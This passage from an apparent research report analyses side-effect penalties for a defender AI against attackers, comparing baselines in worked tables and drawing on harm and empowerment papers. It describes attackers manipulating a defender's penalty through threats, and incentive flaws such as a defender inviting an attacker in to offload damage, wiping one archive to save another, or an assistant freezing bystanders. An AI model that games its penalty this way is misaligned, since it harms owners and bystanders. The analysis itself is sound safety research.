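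## What would have happened without the defender

Every inaction baseline includes a forecast of what the attacker would have done if the defender had not acted, so an attacker can influence the defender by changing that forecast as well as by forging commands. A conveyor belt carries its vase to the end whatever the agent does, but an attacker may strike only when nobody is watching, or make threats to change what the defender expects. The penalties below again come from the formulas, not from experiments.

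### Patrolling an archive that nobody attacks

Suppose an attacker watches an archive for ten steps. On any step when the defender is idle, the attacker erases the archive for good. While the defender patrols, the attacker waits. If the difference between an intact and an erased archive counts as 1, the total penalties after ten steps, before the penalty weight, are:

| Baseline | Patrol throughout | Idle throughout |
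|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0 | 10 |
| Inaction, absolute | 10 | 0 |
| Inaction, truncated | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise, absolute, no rollouts | 10 | 0 |
| Stepwise, absolute, rollouts compared at every later step (γ = 0.99) | 0.1 | 0 |
| Stepwise, absolute, rollouts compared at one later moment | 0 | 0 |

With the inaction baseline and absolute differences, the defender incurs a penalty of 1 at every step because the archive still exists. This penalty comes entirely from the forecast that the archive would be gone without the defender. No attack ever takes place, so a log of these ten steps would look the same as the log of an archive that nobody wanted to attack.

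Rollouts almost remove the penalty because they assume that the defender goes idle after each action. The archive then disappears in both branches, only one step later in the branch with the patrol. The small penalty happens to suit the defender, but it comes from forecasting a patrol that lasts one step, which would protect nothing.

The defender also has to know what the attacker would do if the defender did nothing. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, the agents estimated the result of doing nothing from their own experience, and assumed that the world would stay the same wherever they had not yet tried it. A defender that always patrols never tries doing nothing, so under that assumption it would expect the archive to survive without it. It would therefore incur no penalty for patrolling, but it would also see no use in patrolling. It could only learn otherwise by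 stopping once and losing the archive.

Suppose instead that the attacker strikes an idle defender with some probability at each step, and that the penalty compares the archive's expected condition in the two worlds. If the defender puts this probability at 10%, the archive has a 65% chance of being gone from the baseline world by step ten, and the total inaction penalty with absolute differences is about 4.1. If the defender puts it at 1%, the total is about 0.5. Two defenders could do the same work and incur very different penalties because their beliefs about the attacker differ.

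Operators may find it hard to tell which belief their defender holds. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm of an AI's decision as how much higher expected utility would have been, according to the AI's own internal model, had it taken a baseline decision instead. The paper shows that an observer can put bounds on this harm by studying the AI's behaviour, so the operators would learn it only approximately.

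An attacker who acts at random causes a different problem. Suppose the attacker will erase one of ten servers, chosen by a random number that depends on the exact time. A routine scan by the defender delays the attacker slightly, so server 7 goes down instead of server 3. Compared with the history without the scan, one server is lost and one is saved, so the penalty is 0.2 with absolute differences and 0.1 with truncated ones. Lindner and colleagues take up a suggestion by Armstrong and Levinstein to compare probabilities instead of particular histories. Each server has a 10% chance of going down whether or not the defender scans, so the penalty would be zero. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no method that did this in practice.

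### Never installed, or installed and idle

Armstrong and Levinstein's version of the inaction baseline, in which the AI never came on, comes apart from the usual idle version when people react to the defender's presence. Here are two cases where the archive's fate depends on the version:

| Who reacts to the defender | Archive if the defender never came on | Archive if the defender is on but idle |
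|---|---|---|
| An attacker who avoids guarded archives | Gone | Intact |
| Operators who sent the night guard home | Intact | Gone |

In the first case, the attacker stays away as soon as the defender is on. Under Armstrong and Levinstein's version with absolute differences, the defender incurs a penalty for the archive's survival even if it never acts, and it can escape this penalty only by getting rid of the archive. As a precaution against such effects, Armstrong and Levinstein would put the AI in a sealed box that hides from people whether it is active, so that any visible impact comes from its decisions and not from its existence. But this would also stop the defender from deterring the attacker, who could no longer tell that it was on.

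In the second case, the operators dismissed a human guard because they had the defender. If the defender had never been switched on, the guard would have stopped the attack. Armstrong and Levinstein's version now penalizes standing by, with either kind of difference, and doesn't penalize blocking the attack. The idle version doesn't penalize standing by, as usual.

Armstrong and Levinstein mention a related difficulty in a footnote. If something blocked the AI's start signal, people would probably try again to switch the AI on. Likewise, operators who saw their defender sit idle for a week would repair or replace it. A realistic forecast of what follows if the defender does nothing therefore has to include the operators' response as well as the attacker's, and over a long period it may include a working defence.

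### Destroying one archive to save another

Truncated differences do badly when the defender can cause damage of its own on the way to a rescue.

Suppose an attacker is about to erase two archives, A and B. The defender can save both. It can also wipe B, where the attacker's tools are running, which ends the attack and saves A. If the deviation is the share of archives whose condition differs from the baseline, the penalties at each later step are:

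| Baseline | Stand by | Save both | Save A by wiping B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction, absolute | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Inaction, truncated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Starting state | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

The inaction baseline with absolute differences penalizes saving both archives twice as much as saving one and destroying the other. Relative reachability (RR) widens the gap. If the defender can delete either archive, the undiscounted RR penalties are 3/4 for saving both and 1/4 for saving only one. Under the simpler measure, a defender with a penalty weight of 0.6 and a task reward that concerns only A would gain 0.3 per step by wiping B. Truncated differences penalize neither plan, so the defender would wipe B if that took slightly less effort. Only the starting-state baseline penalizes wiping B but not saving both archives. The stepwise baseline gives the same penalties as the inaction baseline, but applies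 them once instead of at every step.

The penalty also depends on when the defender acts. If it wipes B well before the attack would land, B stays intact in the baseline world for a while. With the inaction baseline and truncated differences, the defender incurs a penalty of 1/2 for every step by which it was early. With stepwise rollouts, it incurs a single penalty of (1 − γⁿ)/2, where n is the number of steps that B would still have lasted. With γ at 0.99, this is about 0.01 for two steps and 0.32 for a hundred. So the penalty discourages the defender from wiping B early, but hardly discourages it from wiping B just before the attack would land.

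Krakovna and colleagues describe this weakness in an example without an attacker. An agent is driving a car on a winding road and will crash if it does nothing. It gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have ruined the car anyway. They suggest that a fail-safe policy of smoothly following the road would be a better baseline, but note that such a policy depends on the task.

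Lindner and colleagues extend the point to every task that needs continuous control. The problem is especially serious for the stepwise baseline, which assumes at every step that the agent stops acting. The ordinary inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over a car that is already moving. A defender activated in the middle of an attack is in that position. The baseline assumes that the attacker ruins everything within its reach, so the penalty misses any damage the defender does to those things, as it does with the coffee in the car.

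### Harm that would have happened anyway

Philosophers call this kind of case preemption, meaning that one event causes a result that another was about to cause. It is a well-known problem for the most widely accepted definition of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, under which an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula for AI systems. For an action a and a default action ā,

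harm = expected value of max( 0, U(outcome of ā) − U(outcome of a) )

where U is the person's utility. This is a truncated difference, applied to someone's welfare instead of to reachability. They define benefit in the same way with the two utilities swapped, so an absolute difference amounts to harm plus benefit. The agent maximizes utility minus λ times the harm, which is again a reward with a weighted penalty.

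Their main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way 80% survive, but the harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2, because half of the patients whom treatment 2 kills would have lived without it. The formula doesn't count the other half, because the disease would have killed them anyway. In this respect they are like archive B.

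Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) give a harsher example in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. A military drone bombs a camp of refugees whom a nearby rebel group was about to kill. The refugees would have died either way, so under the comparative account the drone did not harm them, yet most people would say that it did.

Their own definition of harm requires the outcome to be worse for the person than a default utility, which is roughly the welfare she could expect. It also requires that the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. Their test of causation lets us keep some facts as they actually were while we change the action. In the archive case, the attacker never erased B, because B was already gone. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the wipe, B survives. The wipe therefore caused the loss, and it counts as harm if B's owner could expect B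 to be intact.

They also define strict harm, which requires that the alternative would have led to an outcome at least as good. In their example, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob, to avoid a worse crash with a stationary car. This is harm but not strict harm when compared with doing nothing, and the manufacturer can argue that it was justified. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and he would then have avoided both collisions. If he is right, the harm is strict when compared with that alternative.

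For the two archives, these definitions give sensible verdicts that no penalty in the table can match. If one person owns both archives, wiping B is strict harm compared with saving both, but not compared with standing by, since she at least keeps A. If somebody else owns B, wiping it is strict harm even compared with standing by, because that owner ends up with nothing in either case. The penalty formula doesn't account for who owns what, and it compares the defender's action only with the baseline, not with a better rescue the defender could have carried out.

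Researchers still disagree about how to handle preemption. Richens and colleagues also offer a version of their formula that measures harm along chosen causal paths, which gives the expected answers in the standard examples. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing the paths gives the modeller a lot of extra freedom. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) finds that when a single action is replaced with a no-op, as in the stepwise baseline, the effect may remain even though the action caused it, because other actions that it had preempted can then produce the effect. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) proposes ignoring the backup process and asking what depends on the act in the simplified model. For the wipe, that would mean leaving the attacker out of the forecast.

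A program would need to recognize these cases, which may be the hardest part. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026) compares preemption with switches, in which an event changes only the route to a result that would have happened anyway, and most people would not call the event a cause. On one view it discusses, causal structure alone cannot distinguish the two. A side-effect penalty uses only the transition rule, so on that view the designer would have to supply more information.

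### Threats that change the baseline

An attacker who understands the penalty can exploit preemption. Suppose there are ten archives and the attacker wants to erase only archive 1. The defender can save all ten, or it can use a cruder method that saves archive 1 and four others but wipes the remaining five. The attacker announces that it will erase all ten unless the defender acts, and the defender's forecast includes the announcement.

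| What the defender expects if it does nothing | Differences counted | Save all ten | Save five and wipe five |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker erases archive 1 | Absolute | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| The attacker erases archive 1 | Truncated | 0 | 0.5 |
| The attacker erases all ten | Absolute | 1 | 0.5 |
| The attacker erases all ten | Truncated | 0 | 0 |

Before the threat, both kinds of penalty favour the careful rescue. After it, the penalty on absolute differences favours the crude rescue, and the penalty on truncated differences no longer distinguishes between the two. The threat has therefore removed the penalty's protection from nine archives, even though the attacker has not touched them.

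The attacker could go further and tell the defender to delete archive 2, promising to leave the rest alone if it obeys. The deletion would normally incur a penalty of 0.1, but under the truncated difference it incurs none when the baseline is a world with no archives left. The penalty then does nothing to discourage the defender from obeying, so its choice depends entirely on the task reward. This threat reduces the penalty for doing damage, whereas the earlier threat of reprisals increased the penalty for blocking.

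The threat may be a bluff, and if the defender gives in, it never learns whether the attacker would have carried it out. Operators could tell the defender to ignore announcements and predict the attacker's actions only from its past conduct. The attacker could then carry out one threat against something of little value, which would give the defender reason to believe the next one.

This trick doesn't work against the starting-state baseline, because nothing the attacker says can change a past state. Deleting archive 2 incurs a penalty of 0.1 whatever the attacker threatens. However, this baseline still gives the defender a reason to obstruct the records officer too.

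### Two defenders

Stuart Armstrong pointed out a similar loophole that needs no attacker. Two AIs have the same task, and each will do the whole task if the other doesn't act. The result would be almost the same if either one did nothing, so each measures its own impact as close to zero, even if their joint impact is enormous.

A single defender with an inaction baseline and the absolute, undiscounted version of RR incurs a penalty of 1/3 per step for saving the archive. If a second defender would block the attack when the first doesn't, the archive survives in the first defender's baseline. Blocking then incurs no penalty and deleting the archive afterwards incurs 1/3, so the first defender no longer has an incentive to undo the rescue. But if each defender would wipe B to save A, B is missing from both baselines, and neither defender incurs a penalty for destroying it. In the earlier collateral-damage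 case, B was missing from the baseline because the attacker would have destroyed it if the defender hadn't.

A designer could compute one baseline in which both defenders do nothing. This would again penalize wiping B when the attacker would have spared it, but it would also again penalize the rescue. Armstrong and Levinstein deliberately use joint impact in a scheme where two low-impact AIs together deflect an asteroid.

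The baseline also depends on who sets up the backup. If the operators installed it beforehand, it is part of the baseline from the start. If the defender launches it during an attack, the ordinary inaction baseline leaves it out, because a defender that had done nothing would not have launched it. The stepwise baseline includes it from the next step onward. The defender could then lower its later penalties by changing what would happen if it did nothing, as with the automatic blocking rule in the siege.

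### Routine defence as the default

Much of the trouble comes from comparing a defender with an idle one, so a designer could replace the no-op with a default policy that defends with ordinary competence. Similarly, Richens and colleagues compare a drug with a placebo, but would judge a negligent medical decision against standard clinical practice.

Suppose the default policy blocks any unauthorized attempt to erase an archive and lets authorized deletions through. In the archive example, the baseline after an attack is now P. Under undiscounted RR, blocking incurs no penalty, while standing by incurs 1/3, as does blocking and then deleting the archive. With the two archives, saving both incurs no penalty, wiping B incurs 1/2 and standing by incurs 1. The starting-state baseline gave the same penalties for the two archives, but the new baseline gives the agent no reason to stop the records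 officer's deletion or keep the sushi from its customer, because both would happen under the default policy.

The default policy has to distinguish the officer from the attacker. If it would wrongly block the officer, the penalty gives the defender a reason to block the officer too.

A default policy can also do damage, which then becomes part of the baseline. If the routine response to an infected server is to wipe it, wiping B incurs no penalty. Saving both archives incurs a penalty of 1/2 with absolute differences, so the defender is discouraged from doing better than the routine. Beckers and colleagues make the same objection to the formula of Richens and colleagues, under which an agent that takes the default action never causes harm. But a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that sets off a rare, severe allergic reaction has clearly harmed the patient. Beckers and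 colleagues avoid this problem by using a default utility, which need not result from any default action.

In the comments on Vika's post, Alex Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy and using it for the stepwise baseline in place of inaction. It would capture what should normally happen, and the AUP agent would then improve on it. In the siege of ten servers, suppose the simple policy would block seven of the ten attempts. The totals, with a defender that is working from step 1, are:

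| Stepwise baseline | Differences counted | Block all ten | Block none |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | Absolute | 1 | 0 |
| No-op | Truncated | 0 | 0 |
| Simple policy | Absolute | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Simple policy | Truncated | 0 | 0.7 |

With the simple policy as the baseline and truncated differences, the defender has a reason to match the policy and incurs no penalty for surpassing it, which is roughly what operators would want. But an attacker who can predict the simple policy will use only the methods it fails to stop. The simple policy then loses all ten servers, and the penalties are the same as with the no-op baseline. Operators would need to update the simple policy regularly to keep up with the attacker.

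Updates carry their own risk, which Sawant and Stensrud (2025) demonstrate in *Counterfactual Harm* with three invented tuberculosis treatments. They rank six outcomes from death (1) to a full cure without side effects (6). Under their rule, a new treatment replaces the current one if a patient is at least as likely to do better on it as to do worse.

| Treatment | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 keep latent tuberculosis (4) |
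| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics (3), 1/6 recover fully (6) |

Strong antibiotics do better than no treatment for between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients, so they become the standard. Weak antibiotics then do better than strong ones for between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients, and replace them. But between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients would have done better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. Operators who replaced their routine defence whenever a new one did better in most incidents could likewise end up with one that does worse than the original in most incidents.

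Sawant and Stensrud propose comparing average utilities, which are 3.5 for all three treatments if the ranks serve as utilities. The circle arises because their test counts how often an outcome is worse, but not by how much. The formula by Richens and colleagues measures the size of a loss, so benefit minus harm equals the change in average utility. A series of updates whose benefits outweigh their harms therefore cannot lead back to a worse standard, as long as the utilities stay the same.

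### The future-task method

The method in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* shows how much the choice of default policy matters. In the simple version, each possible future task is to reach some goal state, and the agent earns a bonus of γⁿ for a task it could complete in n steps. Breaking a vase lowers the bonus, because the agent can no longer put flowers in it.

To filter out tasks that would be impossible by default, the paper adds a reference agent that follows the default policy from the start. Both agents then try to reach the same goal, and the bonus depends on the slower one. It becomes γ^max(n, n′), where n and n′ are the numbers of steps that the agent and the reference agent need. In deterministic environments, this creates the same incentives as RR with truncated differences.

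The paper defines interference as departing from the default policy for some purpose other than the current task. To test for it, set the task reward to zero. There is an incentive to interfere if any policy then earns a larger total bonus than the default policy does from the initial state. In the archive example, with no discounting and equal chances for the three goals, the bonus is the following share of its weight β:

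| State | No reference agent | Default: do nothing | Default: routine defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, after blocking | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| D, after standing by | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In the first column, the defender has an incentive to block the attack even without a task reward. Because the default policy is to do nothing, this counts as an incentive to interfere under the definition, just like the incentive to take the sushi. In the second column, the defender has no incentive to block the attack. In the third, it has one again, but this doesn't count as an incentive to interfere because the default policy also blocks the attack. The defender behaves the same way in the first and third columns, so whether its behaviour counts as interference depends only on the default policy.

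The filter worked well in the experiments, which used inaction as the default. When the agents had exact values, those without a reference agent took the sushi off the belt once per episode, and those with one never did. When a neural network estimated the values, agents took it off an average of 0.64 times per episode without a reference agent and 0.05 times with one. The paper's proof covers deterministic environments, which can include an attacker who follows a fixed rule, such as striking whenever the defender is idle, but not one who acts at random.

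The paper answers the complaint that doing nothing can have terrible results. It says that the agent does not cause these results, so they are not side effects of its actions. The default policy should represent what happens anyway, not a safe or effective course of action. This position is consistent, and it seems right for an agent with an unrelated task. A defender's operators can accept it too, if they put everything they want protected into the task reward. It fits less well where people have come to rely on the defender, as with the dismissed night guard. The archive would have survived if the operators had never installed the defender, so it is hard to say that the defender's idleness played no part in the loss.

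### Who decides what is normal

The commenter adamShimi asked Vika whether an impact measure should include a judgement of whether its baseline is good. In some examples the baseline is what should happen, but in others, such as the pedestrian at the red light, it is what should not happen. Only a good default would then deserve protection. Vika replied that impact measures do not include such judgements, and Turner asked how anyone would know what should happen.

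With a routine-defence baseline, the designer must answer Turner's question by specifying which deletions are legitimate and how much protection is normal. This requirement removes part of the appeal of a general penalty.

Beckers and colleagues regard this kind of choice as unavoidable, and consider it a strength of their definition that it makes the choice explicit. They give the example of a customer who decides not to tip a waiter. This seems to harm the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. The causes and utilities are the same in both places, and only the default differs. Similarly, if the archive's owner pays for protection, an intact archive is a reasonable default and the defender should incur a penalty for standing by. If the defender merely happens to be running on the same network, the owner has no claim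 to protection, even though the attack and the defender's options are the same.

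## Whose abilities count, and whether the attacker can be exempted

RR and AUP measure the defender's abilities and not those of owners, customers or patients. The assumption is that people keep their options as long as the defender keeps its own. That is reasonable for a vase in the same room as the defender, because nobody can use the vase once it is broken.

It is less reasonable when the harm falls outside the defender's own systems. Suppose the defender looks after ten servers and has one auxiliary goal for each. An attacker is about to erase the patient records of a clinic in another city, and the defender could prevent this by sending a warning. None of the ten auxiliary values depends on the clinic, so the AUP penalty is zero whether or not the defender sends the warning. This is true under every baseline, so even the starting-state baseline gives the defender no reason to help. The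 defender could also save its own servers by diverting the attacker to the clinic, and the clinic's loss would add nothing to the penalty.

In the comments on Vika's post, Turner accepted the general point, writing that a vase broken on the other side of the planet would never show up in AUP's calculations. Exact RR does better because it counts every state, including those in which the clinic still has its records. But outside a toy world nobody can list all the states, and a practical version would probably cover only those the defender can tell apart.

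If an attacker changes the staff's passwords but leaves the defender's administrator account alone, the staff can no longer open any files, but the defender can still open all of them and so loses nothing by either measure. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) similarly object in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that people can lose their influence over what happens even though somebody else can still bring about the states they want.

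### Rewarding the agent for what others can do

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, count other agents' prospects instead. In their setting, the agent finishes its task and leaves, and then others use the same space, each following a fixed policy. When the agent finishes in state s, it receives a bonus in addition to its task reward. Without discounting, this is

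bonus = α · Σ P(V) · V(s)

Each value function V gives the total reward somebody can expect from state s onward. P(V) is the probability the agent assigns to V, and the "caring coefficient" α sets how much the bonus counts.

They tested this in a simulated kitchen where every action reduces the reward by 1. For comparison, they trained an agent as if it would also be the next cook, using the future-task method without its reference agent.

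| What the next cook needs | No bonus | Agent imagines itself as the next cook | Agent considers the actual next cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed fridge | Next cook fails | 1 extra step, no delay | 1 extra step, no delay |
| A disinfected kitchen, because of an allergy | Next cook fails | 1 extra step, next cook fails | 2 extra steps, no delay |
| Salt on a low shelf | Next cook fails | 1 extra step, next cook loses 1 step | 1 extra step, no delay |
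| A hot oven | No effect | 1 extra step, next cook saves 2 steps | 1 extra step, next cook saves 2 steps |

The middle agent has no allergy and is tall, so it cleans without disinfecting and puts the salt on the top shelf. Its own abilities are a poor guide to what the next cook can do. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) also defines side effects by how they affect other agents, but for a planner that computes all its actions in advance.

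The bonus can have a separate coefficient for each person. In one experiment, a person loses 20 whenever somebody walks through their garden. The agent takes the shortcut through the garden when that person's coefficient is 0, and walks around it when the coefficient is 1. When the coefficient is 10, the agent gives up 50 to build a fence, which defends the garden but forces a third person to take a longer path.

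An earlier version by Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) includes agents that act at the same time. Two agents need the only key to a factory, and the second fails if the first leaves with it. Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the second's by 90, so the first returns it whenever its coefficient on the second agent's reward is above 1/90. If the first agent were a defender and the second an attacker who needed the key to reach the archive, the same coefficient would make the defender hand it over.

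### The owner and the attacker

Suppose the archive's owner has a value of 1 if the archive survives and 0 if it doesn't, and the attacker has the opposite values. The defender's bonus then depends on whom the designer counts and on whether the formula includes a baseline. *Be Considerate* has a version that counts only losses by replacing V(s) with min(V(s), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state.

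| What the bonus counts | Equal weights: block | Equal weights: stand by | Attacker's weight zero: block | Attacker's weight zero: stand by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's prospects, no baseline | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Losses since the attack became imminent | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Losses since before the attacker arrived | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, the attacker's loss cancels the owner's gain, so the bonus gives the defender no reason to act. If the attacker expected a ransom worth 3, the bonus would favour inaction by 3 to 1. The authors acknowledge that different agents' rewards may have very different scales, and an attacker has an incentive to exaggerate its stake. Setting the attacker's weight to zero solves both problems.

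The second row is worse for the owner. When an attack is imminent, the attacker expects to succeed and the owner expects to lose, so V(s₀) is 1 for the attacker and 0 for the owner. Blocking the attack therefore counts as harming the attacker without benefiting the owner. Giving the attacker zero weight removes that harm, but the defender still gains nothing by blocking. A starting-state baseline behaves like an inaction baseline here because the value functions already include what the attacker will do.

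In the third row, the attacker's weight makes no difference, because the attacker had no abilities to lose before arriving and the formula ignores any they would gain. The designer doesn't have to identify the attacker, only a time when the world was in a good state.

A zero weight also removes protection from the attacker's other goals. Suppose the attacker wants to erase the archive but also has nine ordinary goals, such as reading email and paying rent. The defender can block the attack by closing one account or by wiping every device the attacker owns. At zero weight, the two methods earn the same bonus. If the designer exempts only the goal of erasing the archive, wiping the devices still counts as nine losses. This narrower exemption is better, but the designer must judge each goal as well as the person.

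The designer could even make the weight negative. *Be Considerate* gives the example of an agent that puts a negative weight on a deer eating the vegetables in a garden, and builds a fence. With a negative weight on everything the attacker wants, the defender would earn a bonus for wiping the devices even after the attack was over. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that somebody could use negative weights to harm people deliberately.

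### Measures that don't single anyone out

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, count everyone by the same rule. Their AI system doesn't need to know what people want. It estimates how many of the things they might want they could achieve:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ (one person's power, summed over possible goals)

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI) (everyone's power, summed over people)

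C is the discounted probability that the person attains a given goal. The parameter ζ > 1 makes the formula favour reliable options, and ξ > 0 sets how strongly it protects the weakest. Their main result is that a list of axioms leads to these forms. One axiom, anonymity, requires P to depend only on how power is distributed, not on who holds it. Another requires that adding an all-powerful person leave P unchanged. The proposal builds on *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), where they derived algorithms for computing such a measure.

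Anonymity rules out a zero weight for the attacker, but the formula can still favour defence. Suppose the owner can attain four goals with the archive and only one without it, and the attacker can attain sixteen goals, one of which is erasing the archive. With ξ = 1 and every attainable goal certain:

| The defender's choice | Owner's goals | Attacker's goals | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand by | 1 | 16 | −0.09 |
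| Block the attack | 4 | 15 | 1.66 |
| Block it and remove the attacker's other options | 4 | 1 | −0.32 |

The formula favours blocking because the attacker loses little, and it ranks crushing the attacker below doing nothing. But both results depend on how much power people have, not on who is in the right. If the attacker had only two goals, and the owner were a company that had 1,024 goals with the archive and 512 without it, P would be about 0.99 for standing by and about 0 for blocking, so the defender would let the much weaker attacker win.

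Turner sketched a different approach to several stakeholders in 2021. An agent makes one tea and one coffee per turn for two people, and it can switch permanently to making two of either. If its objective gives the coffee drinker more than half the weight, it switches to coffee and can no longer serve the tea drinker, even if the two strike a new bargain later. Turner's remedy rewards the agent for what it could still do for each of them:

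θu₁ + (1 − θ)u₂ + (p/(1 − p)) · [θV₁ + (1 − θ)V₂]

Here u₁ and u₂ are the two people's utilities in the present state, and V₁ and V₂ are the most the agent could still achieve for each. θ is the first person's agreed share, and p is the chance at each step that the agent learns whom to serve. In the drinks example, the agent keeps making both drinks until somebody gives it a new objective.

If the owner and the attacker have equal shares, their present utilities cancel. The remaining term favours saving the archive if the defender has delete rights, because the defender could still erase a saved archive for the attacker later but could never restore a deleted one for the owner. Without delete rights, the two outcomes tie. Turner had spent less than 20 hours on the idea and had not thought much about cases with more than two people.

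Yang and colleagues measured what happens to people whom an AI assistant isn't trying to help. They define a bystander's loss as

loss = J(reference policy) − J(assistant's policy)

J is the discounted sum of how much the bystander's actions influence the state three steps later. Assistants were trained to help one user in small gridworlds, with 100 random layouts for each of four sets of assistant abilities. Depending on those abilities and the training objective, the assistant reduced the bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of layouts. The highest rate came from assistants that inferred the user's goal and repeatedly used their ability to freeze the bystander for three steps.

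Operators might want a defender to reduce an attacker's abilities, but the formula would count that as a loss like any other. When Yang and colleagues trained an assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's influence, the bystander's influence rose in 52% of the 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had reduced it. The user's reward fell, however. Yang and colleagues weighted both people equally and noted that no ground truth determines whom to prioritize.

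The reference policy in these experiments chooses actions at random, which affects who counts as harmed. In some layouts, a box traps the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant leaves the box there. This counts as a loss because a random assistant sometimes moves the box, but it would not count as one if the reference were a no-op.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tests a penalty of this kind on language-model agents that grant each other favours at the expense of an absent team. Penalizing harmful favours cut the rate of harm among favours designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%. The share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. The researchers had decided in advance whose losses mattered, which is harder when one of the parties is an attacker in disguise.

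### Clinginess and scapegoating

Even when the right people are counted, we still have to decide which effects on them the defender should be penalized for. Turner described the dilemma in 2018. If an agent is penalized for what others do, it has a reason to restrain them, which Turner called clinginess and this report has called interference. If it isn't, it has a reason to get others to cause the effects it would be penalized for causing itself, which Turner called scapegoating.

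Turner's own proposal resembled the stepwise baseline with rollouts, except that the agent incurs a penalty only for effects that later happen. This removes the agent's reason to restrain people, but Turner thought the measure would become useless if the agent could manipulate them. The measure would have to distinguish an agent that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase from one that does something harmless, after which the person decides to break it. Turner doubted that any concise rule could do this without value judgements.

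An attacker is especially useful to blame when the damage helps the defender's task. Suppose an outdated server slows the defender's work, and the defender would earn a reward of 0.5 if the server were gone. The server's owner still needs it, so losing it counts as a change of 1, which the penalty multiplies by a weight of 0.6. The table gives the defender's reward minus its penalty, where the penalty counts only losses. In the third column, the attacker can get in only if the defender opens a port. In the last two, the attacker is already inside.

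| What the defender answers for | Wipe the server itself | Open a port for the attacker | Let the attacker continue | Stop the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every loss since the start | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Losses that inaction would have avoided, with rollouts | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Only its own direct acts | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Under the last rule, the defender would invite the attacker in. Rollouts prevent that, as with the firewall port earlier, but the defender still benefits from not intervening. Only the clingy rule in the first row gives the defender a reason to stop the attacker, and that rule would also make it stop the owner from retiring the server.

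Rollouts are a little clingy too. If the defender warns the owner that the server is insecure and the owner then decides to retire it, the forecast includes that decision. The defender incurs a penalty of 0.6, the same as for opening the port to an attacker, so it has a reason not to warn the owner.

A workable exemption would therefore have to spare the defender any penalty for thwarting the attacker while still penalizing it for what the attacker does to others. Value functions make this possible in principle. If the owner's value falls when an attacker wipes the server but not when the owner retires it, a penalty on the owner's losses applies only to the attack, even though the server disappears in both cases. Such a penalty would also distinguish the attacker from the records officer, provided the defender knew what the archive's owner wanted.

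### Holtman and Turner on other players' power

In a 2020 exchange in the comments on Vika's post, Stuart Armstrong suggested that an impact measure needs to represent some of what events mean, since a pedestrian's death is bad but a pigeon taking flight is fine. Vika replied that relative reachability and attainable utility already distinguish these cases, because hitting the pedestrian removes more options. Koen Holtman, who was working on corrigibility, asked whether tuning such penalty terms could capture how people weigh one human life against a number of pigeons or cats.

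Turner answered that impact measures have two purposes. One is to stop an AI from seeking catastrophic amounts of power, which Turner thought might not require such understanding. The other is to prevent undesirable side effects, which would eventually require it. Turner worked on the first and considered the second hopeless without such understanding if the agent is superhuman.

Holtman agreed that power needs less semantic detail, but thought the model should contain at least two players, because power-seeking becomes catastrophic mainly when power-seekers with different goals share an environment. Turner replied that a minimal design shouldn't have to account for other agents' power, only keep the AI from gaining much power itself. Holtman then argued that designers may need to measure several players' power to judge whether a design is safe, even if the agent never calculates it. Holtman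 had similarly needed to add to the model to define a safety property about control over an agent, although the agent's own reward function didn't need those additions.

Turner's minimal design considers only the defender's own power, so it misses the danger of an attacker gaining power. If an attacker goes from controlling one server to controlling ten that the defender never used, the defender's power stays the same and the design has worked as intended. Holtman's distinction helps because the operators could track the attacker's power themselves and put the defence into the task reward, though they would still have to tell the defender whom to defend against.

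### Can the defender work out who the attacker is?

A test that treats anyone who reduces other people's prospects as an attacker would wrongly include the records officer, who reduces the prospects of everyone who reads the archive, and a defender that reduces an attacker's prospects by blocking an attack.

The defender could also put itself in the other person's place. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), which seems to be a paper that Turner and Holtman discussed, estimates another agent's value from the reward the learning agent would get if the two swapped positions. A defender that gains nothing from erasing archives would assign no value to the attacker's success, so stopping the attacker would not count as harm. But it would assign no value to the officer's success either. The method assumes that the other agent shares at least some of the learner's rewards, and it would exempt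 anyone whose aims the defender doesn't share.

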